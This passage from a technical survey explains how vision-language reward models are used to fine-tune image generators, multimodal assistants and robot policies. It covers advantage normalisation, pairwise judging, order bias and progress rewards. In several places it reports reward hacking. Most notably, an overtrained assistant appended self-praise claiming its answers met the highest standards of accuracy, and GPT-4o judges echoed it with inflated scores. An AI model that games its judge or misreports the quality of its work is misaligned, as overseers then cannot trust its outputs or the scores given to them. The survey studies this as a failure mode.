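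Dividing each difference from the mean by 0.224 gives the advantages. For another prompt, the four images are nearly identical in quality and get rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, with a mean of 0.915 and a standard deviation of only 0.0112.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, first prompt | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
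| Rewards, second prompt | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The advantages are the same for both prompts, so a gap of 0.03 between the best and worst image affects training as much as a gap of 0.6. Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 when computing the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about ±1.16 and ±0.39 for both prompts. In general, multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the advantages unchanged.

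This is partly deliberate, because it keeps updates at a similar size whether a prompt is easy or hard and lets the generator keep improving once all its images are good. Random errors by the judge waste effort, but they tend to cancel out over many prompts.

A consistent bias doesn't cancel out across groups. If a judge scores darker images 0.01 higher, all else being equal, the bias is small compared with the differences in quality in the first group. In the second, it could determine the order of the images, and every such group would push the generator towards darker images.

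Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this problem "illusory advantage". They show that, without clipping and the KL penalty, the update size is proportional to $1/\sigma_R$. When they trained a generator with UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. This is consistent with their explanation, but a biased reward model could cause the same drift without the normalisation, only more slowly.

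*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows analytically that the normalised advantage is a biased estimate of the true advantage. It recommends dropping prompts with little variation in reward, using reward models that discriminate better, and adjusting the division by the standard deviation.

### DiffusionNFT learns from good and bad examples

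*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids step probabilities by returning to the pretraining task. It adds noise to a finished image from the generator and has the network predict the velocity. Pretraining treats every image as a good example, but *DiffusionNFT* uses the reward to set how far training should move the network toward or away from each image.

The program first converts the reward into a grade $g$ between 0 and 1:

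$$g = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \mu}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $Z$ is a scaling factor. An average image gets 0.5. The program then forms two velocities from the current network's prediction $v_\theta$ and the prediction $v_{\text{old}}$ of the older version that made the images:

$$v^{+} = (1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,v_\theta, \qquad v^{-} = (1+\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} - \gamma\,v_\theta$$

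The setting $\gamma$ controls the strength of the update, with smaller values giving larger changes. When $\gamma=1$, $v^+$ is simply the current prediction, and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. The loss compares both with the true velocity $v$ of the noised image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[g\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-g)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2\Big]$$

For a good image, the first term dominates and pulls the prediction towards $v$. For a bad one, the second term pulls the mirror image towards $v$, which pushes the prediction away. *DiffusionART* (2026) rewrites the two terms as a single target:

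$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2g-1}{\gamma}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

If $\gamma = 1$, the old prediction is 1.0 and the true velocity is 1.4, then the target is 1.4 for an image with a grade of 1 and 0.6 for an image with a grade of 0. For a grade of 0.5, the target stays at 1.0, so an average image doesn't shift the network's prediction in either direction.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which uses the bad examples, rewards collapsed almost at once. Training also became unstable when they replaced the version of the model that generates the images with the newest weights after every round, so they update it gradually.

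The choice of $Z$ determines whether small differences get magnified. Zheng and colleagues suggest that $Z$ could be the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts. If that were 0.3, the four images with rewards from 0.2 to 0.8 would get grades of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The four with rewards from 0.90 to 0.93 would get 0.475, 0.492, 0.508 and 0.525, and their effect on the network would be 20 times weaker. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation instead would give both groups the same grades, magnifying the small differences again.

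Like Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT needs only a score for each image. It doesn't need to store the path from noise to image, and it works with any sampling method, so the judge can score cleaner images. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, sampling without added noise worked better, especially with PickScore as the reward.

In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Zheng and colleagues had turned off guidance for the starting score of 0.24. With guidance, the generator scores 0.63 before fine-tuning, so a user would see a smaller improvement.

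The three methods compare as follows:

| | ReFL | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward model must provide | A gradient with respect to the image | One score per image | One score per image |
| Can the judge write its score as text? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What training learns from an image | A direction for every number in the latent | One advantage, shared by all steps | One grade |
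| What the program keeps from sampling | One late step | The whole random path | The finished image |
| Main extra cost | Memory for the backward pass through the decoder and judge | Sampling and revisiting many steps | Predictions from an older copy of the generator |

Later work has used both score-based methods, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly follows Flow-GRPO to train a 16-billion-parameter generator, with one reward for visual quality and another for fit to the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses DiffusionNFT, as did Su and colleagues when they tested their CrossPairs reward model.

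### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL from start to finish

Qwen-Image-2.0 generates images from prompts and edits existing ones. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues described how they fine-tuned it with vision-language reward models, which required many decisions beyond the basic algorithm.

They trained three separate reward models for image generation, each returning an expected score from 1 to 5. The alignment reward checks the image against the prompt in order of importance: objects and their number, then attributes such as colour, then positions, then actions. An image that fails on the most important points can't score high, however well it does on the rest. The aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting and texture. The portrait reward covers faces, skin and hair, as well as common faults such as the wrong number of fingers.

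For image editing, a vision-language model compares the result with the original image and the instruction. Xu and colleagues found that such a model often missed slight changes to a person's face, which users notice at once, so they added a face-recognition score.

**Normalisation before weighting.** Each reward is converted to an advantage within its group before the program combines them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sum_{k} w_k = 1$$

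Here $R_{k,i}$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives image $i$, and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. Without this step, a reward that ranges from 1 to 5 would outweigh one that ranges from 0.8 to 0.9. The weights also depend on the type of prompt. The portrait reward gets more weight for portraits, and alignment gets more weight for prompts that ask for written text.

Dividing by $\sigma_k$ separately for each reward magnifies small differences here too. Suppose one image follows the prompt and scores 4.5 for alignment, while another ignores half of it and scores 2.5. Their aesthetic scores are 3.50 and 3.51. With equal weights and only these two images in the group, the first gets +1 for alignment and −1 for aesthetics, and the second gets the reverse. Both end up with an advantage of zero, so a difference of 0.01 in aesthetic score has cancelled a serious failure to follow the prompt.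 In larger groups the rewards would rarely cancel exactly, but the distortion remains.

Another way to combine rewards is to use them in turn. Zheng and colleagues trained first on three learned rewards, including PickScore, and then on the rule-based rewards for GenEval and written text, because the rule-based rewards need different prompts. Their generator reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on written text. It scored 3.49 on UnifiedReward, which was not used in training, compared with 3.03 for the original generator with guidance.

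**Prompt filtering.** Xu and colleagues drop prompts whose images get nearly equal combined rewards. This removes many groups in which training would magnify small differences, but it wouldn't remove the example above, where only the aesthetic scores are close and the alignment scores differ widely. They also filter using images from the generator before training, so the reward gaps may narrow as the images improve.

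Guidance runs the generator with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. When Xu and colleagues used it in both sampling and the training loss, the images eventually became incoherent. Without guidance, rewards rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost its ability to reproduce artistic styles and celebrities' likenesses. They therefore used guidance only for sampling, not in the loss.

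This result seems to conflict with DiffusionNFT, which dropped guidance and still did better on every benchmark tested. The two findings are compatible if the benchmarks don't test the abilities that Qwen-Image lost. None of the rewards in either study measures whether a portrait resembles a particular celebrity, so a generator could lose the ability to produce such likenesses while its scores rise. Xu and colleagues support their comparison only with sample images, not measurements.

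**Training on selected steps.** When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 steps used to generate each image, reward hacking set in and the images deteriorated within a few iterations. They switched to a subset, mostly the noisy early steps, which determine layout and content. Late steps control fine texture, which probably gives the generator more ways to raise the reward without improving the picture. ReFL trains on late steps because its reward model can't score the early estimates of the image. A method that scores only the finished image can instead train on the steps where the reward is harder to exploit.

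Xu and colleagues call their system GRPO-based and describe both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT as background. Their sampler adds no noise between steps, which fits DiffusionNFT better than Flow-GRPO.

**Two specialists into one model.** Training for generation can harm editing, and the reverse, so Xu and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each. They then used distillation to combine them. A student model, which starts from the original Qwen-Image-2.0, makes an image by its own path. At every step, it learns to match the velocity that the relevant specialist would have predicted from the same point:

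$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|v_\theta(z_{t_n}, t_n, x) - v_{\text{teacher}}(z_{t_n}, t_n, x)\big\|^2\right]$$

The student trains on intermediate latents that it generates itself, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. The specialists use guidance and the student doesn't, so the student also learns to reproduce the effect of guidance and needs to run only once per step. This stage uses no reward model, but the student can still inherit flaws that a specialist learned from its reward. In sample images, the student's output looks better than that of a single model trained on both tasks at once.

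### A judge's score and human votes

Xu and colleagues evaluated the finished model on Qwen-Image-Bench and in the arenas. Qwen-Image-Bench uses a learned judge, Q-Judger, to score images from 0 to 100. Q-Judger's training data included more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists. In the arenas, people vote for the better of two images from unnamed models, and the votes determine each model's Elo rating, like those used in chess.

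| | Who judges | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench, overall | Learned judge | 55.23 | 57.84 | +2.61 |
| Text-to-image arena, Elo | Human voters | 1115 | 1193 | +78 |
| Image-editing arena, Elo | Human voters | 1256 | 1349 | +93 |

The benchmark alone would be weak evidence, because Q-Judger and the reward models all learned from human ratings of images. They may share some of the same errors, so a generator that learned to exploit one could also get inflated scores from another. Within the benchmark, the score for creative generation rose by 6.72 points and realism by 4.29, but aesthetics rose by only 1.57 and alignment by 1.64, although each of those two had its own reward. GPT Image 2 leads the benchmark with 64.69.

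The human votes are more convincing because the voters played no part in the training. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 78 points means the new model would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the old one, and a lead of 93 means about 63%. Ratings rose in all eight categories of the text-to-image arena, with the largest gains in 3D modelling and photorealism.

These votes compare the original model with the finished product, so they can't be used to determine how much of the gain came from the vision-language rewards rather than the choice of prompts, the selected steps or the distillation.

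## Should the model score outputs singly or compare them?

GRPO trains on differences in reward between the outputs in a group. A judge can supply those differences by scoring each output alone or by comparing outputs directly. The RewardDance and Qwen-Image-2.0-RL papers seem to disagree about which method works better, but they tested different things.

### Two meanings of "pairwise"

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two image generators with three versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Human evaluators then gave the images scores out of 100 for how well they matched 240 prompts.

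| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Regression layer, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", image and reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having a reward model at all. The reference image added 1.4 points for FLUX.1-dev and 0.6 for Seedream 3.0, though some of that gain may be due to a change in the training loss. The single-image version learned mainly from the Bradley-Terry loss, and the comparison version from predicting "yes" or "no".

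The choice of reference mattered more. Seedream 3.0 scored 83.6 when the references were the best two of 16 candidates, 83.1 with the best two of six, and 82.7 with two candidates and no selection. With the worst two of 16, it scored only 80.6. (These figures may come from a different version of the reward model, since 83.6 is also the paper's score for the version trained on written reasoning.)

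A weak reference may give the generator too little to learn from. RewardDance trains with ReFL, which follows the gradient of the probability $p$ of "yes". If the reward model chooses only between "yes" and "no", that gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the two images are evenly matched and $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when the new image is clearly better and $p$ is 0.98. The references come from the generator before fine-tuning, so they become easier to beat as training continues.

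Xu and colleagues compared two reward models for Qwen-Image-2.0 that were trained on different kinds of labels but both scored each image alone. They call the one trained on preference pairs "pairwise", although it doesn't compare images when scoring.

| | Scores one image alone | Compares two images |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from ratings | Qwen's preferred model | Neither team tested this |
| Learned from preference pairs | Qwen's rejected model; RewardDance's single-image version | RewardDance's main version |

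Xu and colleagues argue that a rating records how good an image is, while a preference records only which of two images is better. This is a reasonable argument for collecting ratings, but they support it only with a set of sample images, and it has no bearing on whether a judge should compare images during fine-tuning.

*Think Before You Score* combines the two kinds of label, though its model still judges one image at a time. For control tasks, *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines absolute and relative rewards. The paper reports that absolute rewards work well when progress is clearly defined, and that relative rewards are more reliable when it is ambiguous.

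### Win rates in place of scores

Wang and colleagues designed Pref-GRPO to stop GRPO from magnifying tiny differences in score. The judge compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[y_i \succ y_j\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the group. The program then normalises the win rates as GRPO normalises any reward.

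They argue that win rates spread rewards out between 0 and 1, which increases the standard deviation. But GRPO divides by that standard deviation. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four nearly identical images got the same advantages from scores of 0.90 to 0.93. Win rates therefore don't stop a trivial difference from counting as much as a large one.

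Comparisons do help in other ways. A bias that adds 0.01 to a darker image's score has no effect unless it reverses a verdict. Win rates also limit the influence of outliers. If one image in a group of eight has an unusually high score and the other seven are equal, its advantage is 2.65. The top image in a strict ranking of eight gets only 1.53, however far ahead it is.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt and UnifiedReward-Think as the judge. For comparison, they trained other versions using scores given to each image separately. Their main test, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the images against one to five requirements per prompt.

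| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2, single scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward, single scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, compared in pairs | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO beat the best single-score version by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, with the largest gains on written text (34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (32.1 to 44.1). The same pipeline generated both the training and test prompts, so the smaller gain on GenEval is probably a better guide to other uses.

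The fourth row is a control that keeps UnifiedReward's single scores but converts them into win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher. This added only 0.70 points, about an eighth of the total gain. The rest came with the new judge, which compares images, writes out its reasoning and has had more training, so we can't tell how much comparison contributed. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the switch to relative rewards is the main source of stability. Their sample images partly support this, since the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures.

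Single scores can also be kept and normalised differently. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* replaces the usual advantage with

$$A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the image's distance from the group's average reward and $\gamma$ is positive. If $\gamma$ is 1, an image 0.3 above average gets an advantage 400 times as large as one 0.015 above. The program then divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, which preserves that ratio. On FLUX.1-dev, this method reached a GenEval score of 0.67, against 0.54 for DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO that normalises within each group.

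Win rates also discard information about absolute quality. The average win rate in a group is always one half, whether the images are all excellent or all terrible. Su and colleagues point out that an absolute score can be used for thresholds and filtering. One editing system, for example, skips groups with a high average reward, and it would need a separate score to do this if it used win rates.

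### The cost of comparing everything

A group of $n$ outputs needs $n$ single scores. Comparing every pair once takes

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

judgements, and comparing every pair in both orders takes $n(n-1)$.

| Outputs in the group | Single scores | Every pair once | Every pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 992 |

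Each comparison involves two images instead of one, and if the model compares every pair, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of images. RewardDance avoids most of this growth by comparing each new image only with references. This takes one judgement for each pairing of an image with a reference, but it also requires finding the references.

Running comparisons in parallel reduces the delay. Wang and colleagues measured judging time per training step on four GPUs, with four groups per step. For groups of eight, judging took 3 seconds with single scores and 7 with pairs. For groups of 16, it took 5 seconds with single scores and 22 with pairs, a little over four times as long for 7.5 times as many judgements.

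### Order bias

A judge that compares two outputs may favour whichever comes first. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) warns that the reward then depends partly on input order instead of quality.

The size of the position bias varies widely. *EditReward* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the better image 55.3% of the time when it was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right. *AesRM* (2026) swapped the two videos in each pair and found that UniRM, a video reward model, changed its preference for 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.4% on another. Text judges can be far more biased. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one judge's accuracy was 75.8% with the responses in one order and 29.6% in the other.

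Single scores can also depend on the order of the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a cosmetic reordering of a text judge's rubric changed the top-ranked answer in 21 to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge tested. But a program can at least use the same rubric order for every output, so that none has an advantage.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, traced order bias into the training reward. Their judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the first image in 62.5% of pairs. Pref-GRPO's released program shows each pair once, with the lower-numbered image first. In a group of eight, image 1 therefore always comes first and image 8 always comes second. If the images are equally good, the expected win rate of image $i$ is

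$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] = \frac{(8-i)(0.625) + (i-1)(0.375)}{7}$$

This gives 0.625 for image 1 and 0.375 for image 8, close to the 0.625 and 0.376 that Chang and colleagues measured. The numbering is unrelated to what the images show, so the bias shouldn't push the generator towards any particular style, but it acts as noise and wastes part of the training.

Their method, Swap-Pair, asks about each pair in both orders and adds up the results. Let $d$ be the judge's preference for image X over image Y, measured in log-odds, and let $b$ be a fixed bonus for coming first. The log-odds for X are $d+b$ when X comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second, so

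$$(d+b) + (d-b) = 2d$$

and the bonus cancels. Suppose $d$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.5. X wins when it comes first (0.8) and loses when it comes second (−0.2). Counting the two verdicts as votes gives a tie, but adding the log-odds gives 0.6, so X wins. This matters because the judge's two verdicts conflicted on 45% of pairs among the images people ranked highest. A bonus that varies from pair to pair wouldn't cancel completely.

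### One judge, five ways of asking

Chang and colleagues also ran the best-controlled test of single scoring against comparison. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, keeping the judge and the criteria fixed and changing only whether the judge scored images singly or compared them. They then used HPSv2.1, a separate reward model, to compare each fine-tuned generator's images with those of the original.

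| How the program asks | Judgements per group of eight | Wins against the original generator (%) | GenEval (67.0 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | 8 | 56.2 | 68.0 |
| All eight images at once | 1 | 55.0 | 68.1 |
| Each pair in one order | 28 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| Each pair in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 63.2 | 68.6 |
| Each pair in both orders, adding log-odds | 56 | 66.4 | 69.1 |

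Swap-Pair beat single scoring by 10.2 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.2). Two of the usual explanations, ties and outlying scores, don't apply here. The single scores were expected ratings from 1 to 10, so they rarely tied, and the program converted them to ranks, so outliers had no extra influence. The remaining explanation is that the judge distinguished similar images better when it saw them together. The differences on GenEval were much smaller.

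The advantage may depend on the judge. Qwen3-VL-8B had no preference training for this task. With judges from the UnifiedReward family, generators trained on single scores won 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Pref-GRPO as released and 60.7% for Swap-Pair. The standard deviation between runs was more than 5 points and there were only eight runs of each, so the 1.1-point gap between single scores and Pref-GRPO could easily be due to chance.

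Human raters preferred the Swap-Pair generator's images to the original generator's in 62.0% of judgements, and to the one-order version's in 54.6%. The raters didn't compare Swap-Pair with the single-score version. Each training step took 81.2 seconds with Swap-Pair, nearly twice the 43.6 seconds it took when the judge saw all eight images at once. The all-at-once version still trailed Swap-Pair after three times as many steps and more total computing time. Chang and colleagues didn't give the single-score version the same extra training.

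Showing all the images at once takes little compute but gives unstable results. Reordering the same eight images changed the judge's top choice in 62.5% of groups. Adding an image that the judge considered worse could also change which of the others won. Across five judges, trying 50 such images changed the winner more often than trying 50 near-copies of one of them, a control for noise. The difference was 22 to 31 percentage points.

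### When verdicts form a cycle

Pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent even without order bias. A judge may prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a group of three, each image has a win rate of one half, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Single scores can't form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent one either because, as Su and colleagues note, it assumes that preferences depend only on the separate quality of each image.

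Chang and colleagues show a real example from Qwen3-VL-8B, which compared each pair of images in both orders. Among three images, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and A came out ahead when the program added up the margins. A fourth image, D, then beat A but lost to B and C. B and C now had two wins each and A had one, so B became the overall winner, although it had lost to A.

When choosing a single best image, Swap-Pair solves this by first removing D. It drops any image that loses to a rival if that rival also beats everything the image beats. D loses to C, and C also beats A, the only image D beats. With D gone, A wins again. The training reward doesn't use this rule because GRPO needs a reward for every image, so a cycle can still distort the training reward. We can't tell from one example how often that happens.

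### Comparing an assistant's answers

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Generative RLHF-V*, applied grouped comparisons to multimodal assistants. Their judge receives a question, a picture and two answers. It writes down the principles that seem relevant, such as clarity or safety, assesses both answers and gives each a score. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge with

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_w > s_l \\ -1 & \text{if } s_w \le s_l \end{cases}$$

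where $s_w$ is its score for the answer people preferred and $s_l$ its score for the other. The preference labels contain no principles, so the judge has to find ones that lead to the right choice. The reward doesn't check whether those principles are the ones people used.

Giving the judge a written set of principles raised its accuracy from 79% to 83% on data like its training data, but lowered it by 3 to 5 points on three unfamiliar datasets. Zhou and colleagues observed that the judge applied fixed principles rigidly, but when given none, it wrote principles suited to the answers it was judging.

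To train an assistant, the program collects $n$ answers to one question and has the judge compare every pair in both orders. The reward for answer $y_i$ is its average score over all its comparisons:

$$S(y_i) = \frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(s(y_i \mid y_i, y_j) + s(y_i \mid y_j, y_i)\Big)$$

In the paper's example, the question is what flavour an ice cream is. One answer just says strawberry. It scores 3 and 2 against an answer that explains the guess from the colour, and 6, 7, 6 and 6 against two poor answers, for an average of 5.0. The fuller answer averages 8.17, and the poor ones average 2.0 and 2.5. Unlike a win rate, this average reflects how much better one answer is than another. Scoring the default group of five answers takes 20 judgements.

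On more than 5,000 answers that people had rated from 1 to 5, grouped comparison raised the correlation between the trained judge's scores and the human ratings from 0.37 to 0.43. For an untrained judge, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.41.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned four assistants and tested them on seven benchmarks. The published abstract gives an average improvement of 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary training with a reward model that returns only a score. The individual results imply a somewhat smaller gain. The table averages these results, in benchmark points, for assistants trained with GRPO. The second column leaves out MM-SafetyBench, where every method made large gains.

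| Reward model | Average gain, all seven benchmarks | Without MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, single scores | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Generative, untrained, grouped comparison | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Generative, supervised training, grouped comparison | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Generative, reinforcement learning, grouped comparison | 14.7 | 10.3 |

Replacing a regression model with an untrained judge and grouped comparison added 2.6 points. Training that judge by reinforcement learning added another 6.9, so most of the gain came from the training. With the trained judge and grouped comparison, performance also rose almost linearly with the number of answers per question, though the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

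Comparing outputs didn't prevent the assistant from exploiting the judge. When Zhou and colleagues trained both models for five passes through the data instead of two, the assistant began praising its own answers. After naming a landmark, for instance, it added that its answer was comprehensive and met the highest standards of accuracy. GPT-4o, which judged some of the benchmarks, often repeated this praise in its assessments and gave very high scores. When the researchers removed the praise by hand, the answers scored below those of the normally trained assistant. They suspect that overtraining had weakened the trained judge's ability to read text in pictures, so it relied on the claims in the answers instead of checking the image.

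## How do vision-language rewards train robots?

A vision-language model can judge an image generator by its finished picture, but it has to judge a robot from video of an attempt that lasts seconds or minutes. It must determine whether the robot has succeeded, or how far it has got. This can be hard because the gripper may hide the handle it is meant to hold, and a cup that the robot has put on a shelf may fall off a second later.

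The robot also chooses new movements throughout the attempt, and each one affects what happens next. Training therefore maximises the total reward over the attempt:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Some judges supply rewards throughout the attempt, while others give only one score at the end, so every other $r_t$ is zero.

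### Progress, completion and comparison

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues introduced Large Reward Models, three judges that output their scores as text. The team trained each judge separately, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Signal | Values | Training | Time per judgement | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | Supervised, on reasoning followed by a score | 0.36 s | Rewards during an attempt |
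| Completion | 0 or 1 | Supervised, on the verdict alone | 0.34 s | Checking success, sorting recordings |
| Comparison of two moments | +1 if the later is closer to the goal, −1 if the earlier is, 0 if the answer is invalid | Direct preference optimization | 7.1 s | Judging the direction of a change |

The training videos come from 24 collections, mostly of real robots. Wu and colleagues took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and used elapsed time as the progress label, so a frame 30% of the way through is labeled 0.3. When the model compares two frames, the later one counts as closer to the goal. They showed the two frames in random order so that the model couldn't learn to always pick the second.

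These labels need no human annotation, but they are crude. If a robot spends half the recording lining up its grasp, the label reaches 0.5 before the robot has touched anything. Training lowered the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302, which is still large. If the eleven labels were equally common in the test, a model that always output 0.5 would have an average error of 0.27, though it would be useless as a reward.

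Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested what such judges respond to. They labelled 1,117 videos of real robots with the moments when each robot made or lost progress, and ran 27 judges on them. One common measure checks whether a judge's scores rise with time in successful videos, but a score based only on elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000 on it. On attempts that went backwards or ended unfinished, the scores of nearly two thirds of the judges usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot knocks over the shelf it has been filling with books, and only five of the nine judges shown lowered their scores.

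### What the three signals did for a policy

Wu and colleagues started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations, and fine-tuned it on simulated tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which clips its updates as Flow-GRPO does but doesn't compare a group of attempts. Instead, a second network $V$ predicts the total reward still to come. Each step produces a surprise $\delta_t$, and an action's advantage adds up the surprises that follow it:

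$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $s_t$ is what the robot's camera shows at step $t$, and $\lambda$ controls how far back the credit reaches. If the judge scores a moment 0.3 too high, the surprise at that step is 0.3 too high, and the actions leading up to it get too much credit. To save time, the program runs the judge only once every 10 steps and reuses its score in between, so one mistake affects ten rewards.

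The policy succeeded 55.6% of the time before this training and 60.7% after training with the simulator's reward, which can use the true positions of objects. The table gives the success rate with each learned signal.

| Success rate (%) | Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 57.6 | 57.0 |
| Comparison | 53.3 | 56.6 |
| Progress | 54.4 | 58.9 |

The progress signal did best, producing about two thirds of the gain that the simulator's reward produced. But Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, and repeated tests of a single policy varied by 1 to 3 points, so the 3.3-point gain is tentative. Training on the sum of the three signals gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy. The comparison signal's range is twice as wide as the others', so it may have had too much influence on the sum.

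Paying for progress at every step also carries a risk. If success ends the attempt, a robot that hovers at 0.9 for 20 steps collects 18 points, while one that finishes at once collects far less. Liang and colleagues describe an alternative that rewards the change in progress $p_t$ instead:

$$r_t = \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the rewards add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so the robot earns nothing by waiting or by undoing a step and repeating it.

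### Choosing which attempts to copy

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the judge on recordings instead of in the control loop. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, had the judge score up to ten frames from each recording, and averaged each recording's three highest scores. A program then duplicated the best recordings, cut good ones off shortly after their peak score, and discarded the rest. The policy learned to imitate the recordings that remained.

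| Successes in 60 trials | Before | Untrained judge | Trained progress judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Both judges scored the same recordings, so the difference in results came from which recordings each one selected. The untrained judge's choices cut the drawer policy's successes by more than half. The trained judge improved results on all four tasks, although the can task's gain of seven successes in 60 could be chance.

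When a recording is judged afterwards, later frames can also clarify earlier ones. *ARS* (2026) describes AI agents that check events across a whole recording before estimating the progress in each frame. On long simulated tasks, copying only the stretches with good estimated progress raised the success rate by 13.7 percentage points over copying everything.

A policy can also learn from comparisons without any reward. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, showed Gemini three frames from each of two clips and asked which clip did the task better. If $c_w$ is the preferred clip and $c_l$ the other, the policy minimises

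$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{S(c_w)}}{e^{S(c_w)} + e^{\lambda S(c_l)}}, \qquad S(c) = \alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with the probability of the robot's own actions in place of a reward model's score. Averaged over four simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a method that first trained a reward model on a vision-language model's comparisons and 51.9% for plain imitation.

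### Where a judge's failures come from

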